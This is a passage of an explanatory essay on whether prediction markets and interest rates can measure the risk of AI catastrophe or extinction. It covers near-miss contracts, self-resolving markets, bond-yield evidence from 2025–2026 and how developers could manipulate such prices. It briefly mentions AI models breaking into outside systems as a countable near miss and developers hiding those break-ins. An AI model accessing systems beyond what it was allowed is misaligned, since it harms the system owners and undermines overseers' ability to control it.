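If the true risk of a disaster is 1% a year, there is an 82% chance that 20 years will pass without one. During that time, traders who bet as though the risk were 0.1% would profit at the expense of those who estimated it correctly. The optimists would then have more money to bet and more influence on the price.

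Armstrong therefore suggests holding markets on near misses, such as nuclear accidents or a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon. Near misses happen repeatedly and leave the traders alive, so overly optimistic traders lose money as often as overly pessimistic ones. For AI, a contract could pay based on how many times models break into outside systems in a year.

As with Weil's punitive damages, someone would still have to work out what the break-ins imply about the risk of extinction, and developers could hide or suppress the break-ins.

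Other bets concern dramatic changes that people would live to see. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agrees to pay Karnofsky $5,000 if, for example, world output at least quadruples by the end of 2044. Karnofsky can win through very good outcomes as well as very bad ones, so the bet is about how much AI will matter and hardly about whether it is dangerous.

Fox suggests betting on the odds that later bettors will accept, since they should know more by then. A trader who bets in 2026 could then collect in 2030 without waiting for humans to go extinct.

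### Settling a market with its last forecast

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) turns a similar idea into precise rules. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own probability. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The final forecast then takes the place of the real outcome.

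Each forecaster earns money for improving on the one before. If the previous forecast was q₀, the new one is q and the final one is f, the score is

f × log(q / q₀) + (1 − f) × log((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))

Suppose the market pays $1,000 per point, using natural logarithms, and a forecaster raises the estimate from 10% to 20%. The forecaster earns $125 if the final forecast is 30% and loses $37 if later forecasters bring the estimate back to 10%.

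The final forecaster is a good judge because they have seen everybody else's forecast, but an earlier forecaster might try to mislead them. The market therefore scores each person only against somebody several steps later, when enough independent information should have arrived to outweigh a false report. It pays the last few forecasters a flat fee. To get about 100 scored forecasters and 20 with a flat fee, the organisers would close the market with a probability of 1 in 120 after each forecast.

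Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if the others are honest. If everybody repeats the same number, nobody improves on it, so the scored forecasters earn nothing. The proof assumes that forecasters are rational, start from the same beliefs and have separate pieces of evidence. AI experts fit these assumptions poorly, because they read the same papers and start from very different views. If they all share a mistake, the final forecast will contain it.

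An ordinary market that settles at its own closing price is a weaker option. Lehmann calls this a bubble without fundamental value, because traders would be guessing only what other traders will pay. One such market correctly predicted the outcomes of 75% of a set of attempts to replicate scientific findings, and the organisers paid out on final prices because the replications were taking too long. But the traders had expected real results to settle their bets, so their success does not show that a market can work without that expectation. The rules that Srinivasan and colleagues devised give forecasters a better reason to be honest, but the researchers acknowledge that tests of related methods have been limited and have had mixed results.

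### What interest rates reveal

People also bet on the future whenever they save. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that long-term interest rates should rise if investors expect AI either to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. People who expect to be much richer would rather borrow and spend some of that wealth now, and those who expect to die have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract lenders.

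A simple version of the standard model is

r = ρ + δ + γg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 2 and consumption grows by 1% a year, the interest rate is 3%. A 1% yearly chance of extinction would raise it to 4%. Growth of 10% a year without any danger would raise it to 21%.

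The chance of extinction matters here because the choice is between saving money and spending it today. It didn't affect buyers of catastrophe bonds, because extinction would make both of the investments they were choosing between worthless.

When Chow and colleagues first made the argument in an online post, real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. They later found that countries with faster growth, or expectations of faster growth, tend to have higher real interest rates. This supports the theory's claim that expecting rapid growth raises rates. The claim that expecting extinction also raises them is harder to test, because human extinction has never happened.

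Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests the opposite. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined American government bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

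In the simple model, yields would fall as much as they did only if an average release cut expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome means extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. It would be odd if faster progress made investors think both were less likely. Andrews and Farboodi also compared ordinary bonds with inflation-protected bonds that mature on the same day. Extinction would make both kinds worthless, so a change in its probability cannot alter their relative price. That price did change, so something else must explain at least part of the fall in yields.

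In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) estimate the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Their estimates have risen by about one percentage point since the lows of 2020 and 2021. But the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day windows around major AI releases, which weakens the case for treating the rise as support for Chow and colleagues. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle.

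Critics had already doubted the theory. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Someone who expected a cure for ageing to go on sale in 2040 might save more to afford it. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe loans falls almost to zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that the gains from AI could go mainly to shareholders, so households that buy safe bonds would expect to consume less. AI might also make government debt safer by increasing tax revenue.

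Nobody can infer the chance of extinction from bond prices when there is this much disagreement over whether fear and hope push interest rates up or down. Even if the simple model is right, a training run with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction within a year would raise the one-year interest rate by 0.01 percentage points. Nobody would notice so small a change or be able to tell from it which developer was responsible.

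### The AI markets of 2026

Real-money prediction markets now handle billions of dollars a month, but little of that money is bet on AI. Asterisk (2026) found that a few dozen AI markets on Kalshi and Polymarket had attracted about $25 million of trading by March 2026, mostly on which company would have the best model on a given date. Kalshi settles its weekly version using rankings from Arena, a site where users vote for the answers they prefer, so a developer could win with either a very dangerous model or a very safe one.

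Neither platform appears to offer a contract on human extinction. The play-money site Manifold has hosted questions close to the subject. One, *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*, is a bet on whether Yudkowsky would then admit he was wrong. If every human dies within two years of the economy becoming mostly automated, the market resolves to "N/A", which cancels the bets. The price is therefore a forecast that assumes people survive, and it doesn't measure how likely survival is.

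Trading in contracts on wars and other risks is much larger, at $3.8 billion across 2,821 markets. Asterisk finds these markets useful for following a crisis already in the news but sees no sign that they detect new ones. Kalshi's weekly markets on COVID-19 attracted only about $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant arrived, one of them implied a 3% chance that German cases would pass a certain level, and they then did. A market on obscure AI incidents could easily attract as little money.

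### When a price becomes a charge

A developer owes nothing when the price of one of these bets changes. If the price implied a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe, the news might worry investors or help an insurer, but the developer's costs would change only if somebody used the price to set a fee, premium or deposit.

The developer would then have a strong reason to push the price down. Suppose a government charges a fee equal to the market's probability multiplied by $1 trillion. At a price of 0.2 cents, the fee is $2 billion. Halving the price would save the developer $1 billion, which is 40 times the value of all the AI trades that Asterisk counted.

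If people would survive the disaster, other traders could buy the contracts the developer was underpricing and push the price back up, though they would need a lot of money and might have to wait years to get it back. They would have no reason to do this for extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect. The developer could push the price to zero and keep the buyers' money without ever having to pay out.

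A market that settles on its last forecast would give traders a reason to resist, but the payments would have to be very large. The forecaster in the earlier example stood to gain $125 or lose $37, too little to restrain an employee whose company could save $1 billion. The government could ban developers' staff from trading, but the market would then lose the people who know most, as with a survey of experts.

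Large bets on accidents might also tempt someone to cause one. In the discussion below Fox's post, one reader predicted that a big enough prize would lead wicked people to "do something horrible to win a bet". Another replied that anyone can already buy oil futures and blow up a pipeline, yet terrorists do not seem to fund their operations this way. This is only partly reassuring for AI, because an employee with control over a safeguard could cause an accident just by turning it off.

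Instead of using the price, a government could make developers bet on their own safety. Suppose a developer had to buy one billion "no" contracts on a major accident with its own systems, at 98 cents each. It would pay $980 million in advance and get back $1 billion if there was no accident, or nothing if there was one. People who feared an accident could buy the "yes" contracts at 2 cents each, as a form of insurance. The developer would have $1 billion more to lose from an accident, but in the first section's example, where halving a 1% risk costs $2 billion, that would add only $5 million a year to what it saves by being careful.
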